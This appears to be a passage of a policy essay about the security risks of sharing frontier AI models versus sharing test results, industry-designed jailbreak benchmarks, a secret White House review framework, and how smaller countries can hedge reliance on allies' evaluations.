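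Anthropic had limited the model to around 50 organisations, but it also had to trust their contractors and its own. A chat group had access to the model about nine weeks before CISA could use it. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had "no evidence" of any effect on its own systems (Tech Brew, 2026).

The risk of a breach grows quickly as more organisations get access. If each had, for illustration, a 0.5% chance a year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200, roughly the size of Project Glasswing by September. The White House cited security when it opposed wider access to Mythos Preview in the spring, according to CEPA.

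A good argument for sharing test results instead of models is that a restricted report does not give anyone another way to use the model. A leaked report can still do damage, because it may describe a flaw or suggest a line of attack, but a leaked success rate is nearly harmless. Rates, times and costs are the results most standard-writers need, and they are also the easiest to protect.

Developers also gain influence when the rules rest on tests they helped to design. When Fable 5 returned at the start of July, Anthropic announced that it was creating a standard benchmark for jailbreaks with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. The benchmark would measure what a jailbreak lets someone do, not just whether one exists. That is a sensible change, and these companies know more about jailbreaks than most governments. But if a regulator adopted the benchmark, the companies would have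 designed the test of their own safeguards. The regulator should at least set the pass mark itself and add its own private tests.

Secrecy about how the White House reviews models adds to that influence. If standard-writers know the review framework only through the companies that have read it, those companies can choose what to pass on. More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

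A country that relies on an ally's test results can lose them with little warning, as Britain lost its early access in September. New Zealand, for instance, could have lost a source of evidence because of a dispute between Britain and the United States in which it had no part.

Such a country can protect itself fairly cheaply by taking results from more than one ally, recording which parts of its standards depend on them, and keeping a few testers who run the same tests on open-weight models. Those testers would learn of a new danger months late, but they would know whether the allies' earlier figures were about right.
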